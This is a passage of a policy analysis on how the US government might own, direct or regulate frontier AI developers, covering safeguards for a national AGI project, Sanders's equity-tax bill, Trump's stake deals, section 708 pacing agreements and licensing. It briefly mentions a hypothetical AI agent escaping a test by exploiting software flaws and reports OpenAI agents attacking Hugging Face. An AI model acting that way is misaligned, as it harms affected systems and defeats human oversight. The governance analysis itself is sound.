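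People who favour speed also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may eventually need them as assistants, so a faster project might learn sooner how to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument but reject the case for racing. They think a race would leave too little time for safety research to work. The disagreement is partly about how a project would use its lead, and advocates can't guarantee that later officials would use it to improve safety.

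Even a cautious project would address only some of the dangers. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the risk that people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that each do what their users want, until society no longer depends on human judgement. Ordinary business competition could cause this years after the project had built its AGI.

The evidence on safety effort is more about incentives than results. Companies have weakened safety promises under competitive pressure, and government officials have pressed a company to remove safeguards. Whether a state project would produce safer models is conjecture.

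### Seven safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make such a project less dangerous if it did. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance. She wants the project to keep measuring how hard it is to control AI, to remain willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and to plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. She then proposes seven safeguards:

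1. **Fast reporting.** Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, an American intelligence system that cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. Staff could also dissent anonymously through a representative.
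2. **Power to pause.** Any technical employee could have a training run halted, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could order a halt as well. Before training a model, adapting it, using it internally or giving it new permissions, its developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.
3. **A board with legal authority.** Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts whose approval the project would need to train or use its largest models. A supermajority would have to accept each safety case. The board would judge technical safety but would not decide how the country should use its AI.
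4. **Separate auditors and risk forecasters.** An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. A different team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk wouldn't also be the ones measuring it.
5. **Independent intelligence on rivals.** A separate office would track foreign progress, because the people building AGI would have a reason to exaggerate it. The office would also prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of weights and an attempted coup inside the project.
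6. **Research on verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, including controls built into chips. This work would need less secrecy, so other countries could help. American and Soviet scientists tested ways to measure each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, while their countries were still rivals.
7. **Limits on automated research.** The board would approve limits on how much authority AI systems could have over research and how much they could speed it up. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up.

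The second safeguard would be hard for a government that wanted to win a race to accept. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules strictly would have to stop until the science improved. She accepts this and says the project should prepare for it. The same condition would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's programme, which it proposed in order to race to AGI.

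Her board would also depend on politics. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the members of one of her models, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but that board can only make recommendations to the Energy Department. A president who disliked a binding board could nominate more agreeable members or ask Congress to change the law. She considers the wider danger of concentrated power outside her paper's scope.

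Most of the seven safeguards don't require a single project. Private developers could adopt emergency reporting, rights for dissenting staff and separate risk forecasters, and the White House accord already includes internal monitoring and outside audits. A single project would also let the state apply one set of limits to all frontier development in the country. A licensing law could do much the same, though regulators would have to enforce it against companies that knew more than they did.

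This is why Hadshar and Davidson think that doing either arrangement well matters more than choosing between one project and several. They also sketch a compromise. One closely supervised project would do only the initial, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as the best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Developers would no longer race to train the largest model, and customers could still choose among suppliers. But the project would still hold the most capable model in the country, and someone would have to make sure that it kept sharing its models.

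## Who would gain power and money from public ownership?

Some people support public ownership of AI companies for reasons that don't depend on fear of AI or fear of losing the race. Some want citizens to share the profits, especially if AI takes their jobs. Others object to a few executives holding so much power, however carefully they use it. These two aims call for different policies. A government can share a company's profits without having any votes in it, and a veto is enough to restrain executives even if the government receives none of the profits.

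### Sanders's bill to take half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their stock, in shares. The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, according to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies would have 90 days to hand over the shares, and a company that reached the threshold later would owe the same tax.

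A company such as Google would also have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the AI company could not own the other business, lend to it or share directors with it.

Seven commissioners would manage the shares. Congress would draw up a bipartisan list of candidates, the president would nominate from it and the Senate would confirm the nominees. No more than four could belong to one party, and the bill reserves seats for representatives of labour, privacy, public safety, AI safety and fund management. The commissioners would vote the shares to block decisions that harm the public. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* described an early version that also gave the government equal representation on company boards, which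 the summary doesn't mention.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, values the fund at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each American. The bill also lists health care, education and housing as uses, but money spent on those would not be available for cheques to individuals.

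The payout could also weaken the fund's control. Unless the companies started paying large dividends, the fund would have to sell about a twentieth of its shares every year to raise the cash. After ten years, its 50 per cent stake would be down to about 30 per cent.

Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI companies built their models on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, replies that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders's argument supports paying somebody, but it doesn't justify giving all the money to Americans, since people all over the world created the text and pictures used to build the models.

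Other critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. To prevent such moves, the bill would tax companies that go overseas but keep their American managers or most of their old shareholders. It could do less to stop founders from starting companies abroad.

In June, Sanders told Fortune (2026) that the bill had no cosponsors, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in January unless he introduces it again.

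### Trump's "partnership" and Ackerman's confiscation

President Trump's proposal was vaguer. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June, as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The talks were reportedly about companies giving the government shares voluntarily, and the idea came partly from the industry. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Sam Altman raised it with Trump in 2025. Trump's officials disagreed about the proceeds. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to use the shares for Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

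By July, OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the time, if other AI companies did the same. Ziady (2026) notes in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that the plan might need an act of Congress. If the government paid out 5 per cent of the stake's value every year, as Sanders's fund would, each American would get only about $6 a year from OpenAI's stake. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave up 5 per cent, the annual payment would be about $100.

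No frontier developer had announced such a deal by early December. In an interview with Time around the start of October, Trump said only "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In late November, he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

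In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick describes the partnership as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. There is no public evidence of an explicit bargain, but the timing explains his suspicion. In June, shortly before news of the talks with OpenAI came out, the White House had asked the company to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and a company in that position can't easily refuse a president who asks for shares.

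In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take full ownership of the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls this a "sovereignty question" because he thinks a few oligarchs hold a weapon of mass destruction. He writes that outsiders can't tell whether these men are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. He also objects to a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

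Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer allows requisition, and the Constitution requires compensation. But his argument about sovereignty doesn't depend on the Act. If AI is comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, few people would want it to stay in private hands, and the dispute would be about which public body should control it.

### What different stakes let a government do

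The Trump administration has already bought stakes in many other companies. No agency publishes an official list, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, so CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses the Cato Institute's count. CBS's headline exaggerates a little, because 22 of the 41 deals had only been announced, 15 had closed and four had partly closed, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*.

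These deals give the government very different amounts of control. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, a 9.9 per cent stake, for $8.9 billion in federal subsidies. Intel called this passive ownership, with no board seat or other rights to govern the company, according to Trend's *USA neuvažujú o podiele v Nvidii, zamerať sa chcú na kľúčové odvetvia*. At US Steel, the government has a golden share, which lets it appoint a director and gives it the final say on closing plants, cutting production and moving jobs abroad, according to Enikos.gr's *Σκάνδαλο Nvidia*.

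In July 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick asked for 51 per cent of Pure Lithium, a battery startup. The company offered 9.9 per cent, but its lawyers wrote that the Commerce Department was "fixed on 51%". The Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* expresses doubt that any law authorised the demand.

| | Passive minority stake | Golden share | Half the votes | Majority of votes |
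|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Intel | US Steel | Sanders's bill | The offer to Pure Lithium |
| Can the state block a decision? | No | Yes, if the agreement lists it | Yes, if it goes to a shareholder vote | Yes, through the board |
| Can it replace the chief executive? | No | No | Only with help from other shareholders | Yes, through the board |
| Share of the profits | Small | None from the golden share itself | Half | More than half |

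With exactly half the votes, Sanders's commissioners could stop the other owners from choosing new directors, but they would need at least one ally to choose their own. With 51 per cent, they wouldn't need one. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't normally vote on whether to release a model, so a golden share could be more useful for safety. An agreement could let the state veto the decisions that worry officials, such as starting a very large training run or moving model weights abroad, without having to buy half the company.

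A president can also influence a company without owning any of it. Nvidia's board had ruled out bringing back Jensen Huang as chief executive, but reversed itself after Trump sent senior officials to persuade its members over a weekend in November. Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do" (The Business Times, *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*, 2026). The table therefore understates a government's power over a company that has other reasons to please it.

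### A president who needs fewer people

The most serious objection to public ownership is that it could give one elected leader too much power. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In 1973 President Richard Nixon's attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Nixon found another official to do it, but the public outcry helped end his presidency.

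If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a president would have less reason to worry about such refusals. He could use AI to fly armed drones, search citizens' records and break into his opponents' computers, with a few loyal technicians instead of thousands of people who might object.

Voters could lose influence too. The US government gets most of its revenue by taxing what people earn, so it needs their cooperation. A government funded by its own AI could manage without it. A public dividend might make this worse, because citizens would depend on the government for part of their income. Norway has a huge state fund and is still a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

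This is a forecast, since no existing AI can replace an army or a civil service. A president could also get much of the same power by contracting with private developers. But a private developer can refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, whereas the managers of a state-owned developer would answer to the president. His appointees could also train the model to obey even his illegal orders, and people outside the project might not find out. Similar concerns underlie Katzke and Futerman's warning about coups and Hadshar and Davidson's main reason for opposing a merger.

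Sanders replies that "fewer than a dozen Big Tech oligarchs" already control AI. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and some founders hold special shares that protect them even from their investors. A company whose AI could take over computer systems anywhere might eventually become too powerful for the state to restrain.

For now, companies are less dangerous than the state because they have no army or police, and courts can imprison their executives. If the state abuses its AI, no higher authority can stop it. The two dangers can also combine, because a president and a few friendly executives who share the profits have less reason to restrain each other.

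### Which checks would survive?

| | Passive minority stakes | Sanders's fund | One state-owned developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Companies can sue the government | Companies can sue, but half their votes belong to a public body | Managers have little reason to sue |
| Congress | Passes laws, though Trump has made deals without its approval | Lists the candidates, and the Senate confirms them | Controls the budget, unless the developer earns its own money |
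| Competing developers | Remain | Remain, with the same half-owner | None at home |
| Public reporting | Companies report; officials disclose little about the deals | Depends on the commission | Depends on what officials classify |

The courts would lose the most power under full state ownership, because judges can act only when somebody brings a case. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon's blacklisting in court because it was a separate company. A state-owned developer would be very unlikely to sue the president who appointed its managers. Employees or citizens might sue, but they would find it harder to learn what had happened and to show that it had harmed them.

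Sanders's commission is meant to be independent of the president, which makes it a better safeguard than Trump's direct deals. But that independence may not last, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. If a president could also dismiss the AI commissioners, he might influence half the votes in every large AI company.

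Public ownership would also weaken competition, because an investor who owns half of both OpenAI and Anthropic gains little when one takes a customer from the other. The bill tells commissioners to promote fair competition, but they could raise the dividend more easily by letting the companies compete less. A golden share in each company avoids this problem because the state wouldn't profit from higher prices.

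The Senate's defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days to send the defence committees the unredacted terms of its past investments, but it would also authorise the Pentagon to buy more stakes in suppliers of minerals and batteries. Democrats have said they want to investigate the deals, but Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how to use inherited stakes for their own goals. Supporters of a stake therefore have to trust later presidents with it, as well as the one who acquires it.

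### A regulator that owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company also regulates it, taxes it and buys from it. DeHaven compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. In Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*, Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says a state tends to give more support to a company it has put money into.

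In AI, the conflict would be sharpest when officials had to decide whether to delay a dangerous model. If a delay reduced the value of AI shares by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, twice its annual payout. Each American's $1,000 would fall to about $900, so voters too would have a reason to oppose a delay. A catastrophe would cost the fund far more, but officials would see the cost of a delay immediately and might never learn whether it had prevented anything.

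The US government already has a conflict like this. Under a January 2026 rule, it takes a cut of roughly 15 to 20 per cent, according to Mint, when companies sell certain AI chips to China, so it earns money when its own officials decide that a sale is safe. The rule has probably raised little so far because Nvidia's H200 shipments have been halted.

Officials can have personal conflicts of interest too. CBS News reports that Trump holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage them independently. According to ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, 380 of Trump's political appointees or their spouses have financial ties to Nvidia. These conflicts already exist, but public ownership would give the same people more decisions to make about companies they profit from.

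Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both outright ownership and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes. He thinks officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and he fears for free speech and innovation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also stressed the risks of government ownership, according to Investor.bg's *Тръмп даде сигнал за интерес на правителството към собственост в АІ компании*.

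Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. This is a good way to share profits. The federal corporate tax already takes 21 per cent of taxable profits, without giving officials a vote or a reason to favour one company over another. Its main weakness is that a company that spends everything on growth may pay almost no tax for years while its shareholders become very rich. A non-voting government stake would capture some of that gain, but the regulator would still profit from the companies it regulates. Taxes also don't limit what executives can decide, so they don't address objections to private power.

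### Public AI alongside private companies

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes "public AI", two measures meant to limit private power without taking over the companies. The government would build and run some AI of its own, and it would regulate private companies somewhat like public utilities to protect competition and prevent abuses of power.

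Sitaraman and Pascal divide AI into four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. They propose that the government build more public data centres, train models on them, organise public data for training and hire its own experts. They consider hiring the critical part, and blame years of contracting out for high fees, uneven work and failures such as the launch of the federal health insurance website. Public experts could also judge what private companies sell, which would help a government whose own AI testing centre is small.

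Sitaraman and Pascal use the fear of losing the AI race to argue for public AI. Companies say that the United States must leave them largely unrestrained to beat China, but Sitaraman and Pascal reply that depending on a few dominant firms is itself a risk to national security. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers access to computing power and data, comes closest to what they want, but they consider it too small and not truly public.

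This plan would preserve more checks on power than the other forms of ownership, because private developers could still compete and sue, and officials wouldn't profit from their shares. But a president could misuse a public model too, and a private company's refusal to cooperate would matter less if the government had a good model of its own. The danger depends on how capable the public model is. One that helps agencies process benefit claims and check companies' safety tests would add little to a president's power. A model that matched the best private ones would raise most of the same problems as a nationalised developer, and would cost far more than the researchers' pilot.

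## Could the government direct AI companies without owning them?

A government may be able to make AI safer without owning the companies that build it. The Defense Production Act gives a president little power to order a slowdown, but section 708 lets him invite competitors to agree on one. Without that section, the agreement would risk violating antitrust law. An agreement among rivals to limit output is one of the clearest antitrust violations, even if they mean well. Courts are more lenient toward shared safety standards, and they could treat a joint slowdown as either one.

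AI developers already face this problem. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

### How a section 708 agreement works

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that the country's defence, or its preparations for it, may be under direct threat. He can delegate the remaining work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
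2. That official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the attorney general's permission to go ahead.
3. The official publishes rules for making agreements at least 30 days before they take effect.
4. Officials and companies draft the agreement at meetings that they announce at least seven days ahead. The attorney general and the FTC's chair attend or send someone, and both receive a full transcript. Outsiders may usually attend or send written comments.
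5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
6. The agreement lasts five years unless officials renew it. A federal employee attends the companies' meetings, and either the attorney general or the official in charge can change or end the agreement at any time.

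A company that follows the agreement has a defence against civil and criminal cases under federal or state antitrust law. The company must prove that the agreement covered what it did, and officials must have actively supervised the agreement. The defence also covers talks held while drafting, but only if the president started the process. If Sam Altman and Dario Amodei agreed privately on a slowdown, they couldn't ask for protection afterwards.

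A separate defence covers broken contracts. A developer could use it against its customers if it delivered a model late mainly because it was carrying out an agreement during an emergency, though it would still have to limit their losses.

The process can take months. President Trump delegated these powers for Covid-19 on 27 March 2020, and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, dates the resulting agreement with manufacturers and distributors to 17 August, 143 days later. That agreement was due to expire in August 2025 under the five-year rule. A newer one covers nuclear fuel, from uranium mining to reprocessing. The Justice Department announced its approval of the latest version in April 2026 (*Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary Agreement*).

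Both agreements were meant to increase supply, so it is less certain that section 708 can support a slowdown. Until 2009, agreements had to serve preparedness and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress then broadened the purpose to helping provide for the national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The current text therefore seems to allow companies to agree to hold back a model that could break into power grids. But the section's heading still mentions expanding production, and a court might hesitate to approve an agreement that restricts it.

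Neenan and Nicastro note in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023) that section 708's antitrust protection is permanent. A president could therefore still use it if most of the Act lapsed on 11 December.

### Sharing incidents and agreeing to wait

The easiest agreement to reach would probably be one on reporting incidents. Members could agree that if an AI agent escaped from a test by exploiting a flaw in widely used software, its developer would tell officials and the other members within 48 hours how the agent got out, so that they could fix the same flaw. Companies would lose little by joining, because such a report needn't reveal how they trained the model.

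The attorney general might doubt that such an agreement was necessary, since companies can probably share much of this information legally already. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests a simpler solution, in which the government could issue guidance or create antitrust "safe harbors" for particular kinds of safety information that developers exchange through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

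An agreement on pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development, would need section 708 more. *Coordinated Pausing* offers a template in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities, pause some of their work if they find any, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
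- Developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
- They all use the same auditor, and pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires them to run the tests and pause.

Section 708 could protect the second and third versions, but the fourth needs a new statute. For example, four developers might agree that once any of them trains a model that passes a test of AI research skill, none of them will use such a model to build its successor for 60 days. Government evaluators could run the test.

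However, no company has to join. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stayed out could therefore take the lead after one or two waiting periods, and the others might refuse to sign without it. Officials could pressure the holdout through government contracts, but then the agreement would not really be voluntary.

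Foreign developers would also be outside the agreement. Section 708 doesn't bind Alibaba, and its defence wouldn't protect an American company from European competition authorities.

### Information, security and computing power

The Act's other powers could fill some of these gaps. An order to report incidents to the government would apply even to companies that refused to join an agreement.

Obeying such an order could take very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule President Biden's officials proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea during the public comment period, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed the need to keep the information secure.

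Government funding could help AI companies protect their models from theft. Neenan and Nicastro note that Title III lets the government buy equipment and install it in private facilities, which could include hardware that guards model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping the most capable states is harder. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants agencies to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. It would make sense to do this before paying companies, because otherwise taxpayers might fund protection that developers would have bought anyway.

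A rated order could also make a cloud company run evaluators' work before other customers' work, which would help when a test involves running many copies of a model for days. But that priority wouldn't give evaluators access to the model. Large technology companies agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre review models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. If a developer later withdrew, officials would have to make the doubtful argument that an unreleased model was something the developer already supplied.

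Unlike section 708, these powers are not permanent. If Congress let the Act lapse, officials could still supervise an agreement but would lose their main tools for dealing with companies that had not joined it.

### What the companies have asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

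The Institute for Progress examined the letter's claims. It found real but uncertain evidence that companies are close to automating AI research, and mostly qualitative arguments that this would be dangerous. A simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation, showed no recent acceleration in what models can do. This evidence is enough to justify preparation, but not enough for officials to know when to slow companies down.

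Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) explains that Amodei changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build better AI systems and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei also wanted independent evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with roughly an employee's access could look for what the company had left out. Amodei compared this with bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time.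 Embedded evaluators would also need someone with the power to act on their warnings.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises:

- Companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
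- Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Embedded evaluators would check safety measures from inside.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- A regulator could stop companies from training or using models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

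Anthropic also acted alone, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promising to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, but smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time. The 14-day wait is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everyone, presumably because a company that waits alone falls behind.

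Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, developers would need to have safeguards in place before their systems crossed each threshold. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. To measure a model's intelligence, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate the score differently, so they would need to agree on a method before they could enforce a common limit.

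OpenAI didn't explain what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. But it has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, UA.News' Chinese edition reports. A section 708 agreement could make one lawful and could include waiting periods and embedded evaluators, but giving a regulator the power to block a model would take a new statute.

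Leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Some critics say none of this is enough. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that good management and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe, and calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a waiting period would mostly delay the danger.

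### Approval before training and release

Amodei had already asked for a regulator that could block models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in June 2026 he compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before anyone may sell them.

*Certified Safe* (2024) works out such a system in detail. A developer would need permission to start a training run above a large computing threshold. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would develop and agree to security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the developer would receive a document stating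 how it could use the model and which precautions it had to maintain.

According to the paper itself, nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable experiment for each one. A company might also use a model internally without permission. Belfield describes one way to catch secret training. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run, though the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

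*Certified Safe* supports the comparison with aviation by counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Investigators found that the FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. An AI regulator would depend even more on developers' expertise, at least at first.

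Winter and Bullock oppose such licensing for now because governments are bad at predicting technology. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition of which models are covered, and they prefer rules that take effect only when a specified danger appears.

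Drug regulation shows how such a system can grow. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress first required evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. The regulator had 60 days to reject a drug, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. The longer review may well have been justified, but a developer has reason to suspect that a 90-day wait would also be extended.

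### A partnership with allies

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies carry out frontier training together at secure sites. The project would be centralised, but several governments would share it. They would begin with a pilot, increase their investment if it worked, bring in the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give countries and companies a reason to join.

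Belfield thinks this partnership would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or a large technology company. Allied officials could object if Washington tried to misuse the AI, which is an advantage over a purely American project. But the president would still have the most influence if the chips and companies were mostly American. And once the partnership had absorbed its competitors, few outsiders could judge its work.

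Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to establish. His plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. He accepts that the case for his plan becomes much weaker if developers find a much cheaper way to train frontier models.

### Building the state's capacity first

As an alternative, Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which the government avoids heavy regulation now but prepares to regulate well later. They want reporting requirements, outside audits, more government testing and protection for whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law already protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks.

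The word "radical" refers to cost. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would be worth the money. That argument is too broad, since it would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping. It works better for specific measures that are cheap and useful anyway.

IFP recommends 23 measures and says they should be worth having even if AI never automates its own development. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, about eight times its current budget. Another is a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its computers are doing, which could help with a later agreement between countries.

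IFP also proposes a more precise form of pacing. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company did that research anyway, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research or into making existing AI more widely available. Companies might resist this less than a shutdown, because they could keep using their chips and earning money from them.

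Preparation alone doesn't stop a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock accept that it may at some point no longer be enough, and Amodei would say that point is close. Winter and Bullock also argue that expertise takes years to build, which weakens their case for preparation if automated research arrives by 2028, as leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated.

The table compares these approaches with a section 708 agreement. The ratings are rough judgements.

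| | Speed | Legal footing | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 agreement | Months | Existing law, untested for a slowdown | Moderate: officials supervise, but can end protection at will |
| Approval before training and release | Probably years to set up | New statute | Depends on the regulator's independence and on appeals to courts |
| Allied partnership | Years or decades | New funding and agreements with allies | Allies can object, but few competitors remain |
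| Building capacity first | Can start now, but takes years to finish | Mostly budgets and modest new laws | High, because officials gain knowledge but little power to command |

A government could combine the first and last by setting up incident sharing within months while it hired the people it would need to judge a waiting period.

### Would China go ahead anyway?

Any American slowdown uses up some of the country's lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose a developer trains two much more capable models a year and waits 60 to 90 days each time before using them in research. It would wait four to six months of the year. If its research ran at half speed during that time, it would lose two to three months each year. A six-month lead over a rival that kept its usual pace would then last two or three years.

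These numbers are invented, but based on them, waiting periods seem sustainable for a while, though not indefinitely. Amodei himself rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

IFP recommends lengthening the American lead and using the time to negotiate. It calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on an American model's outputs. It also wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare shared guidelines and ways of checking compliance with them. These goals may conflict, because China could see stricter export controls as a reason not to cooperate. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, slower American releases would slow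 them down too, so waiting would do less harm than the example suggests.

### Who would write the rules?

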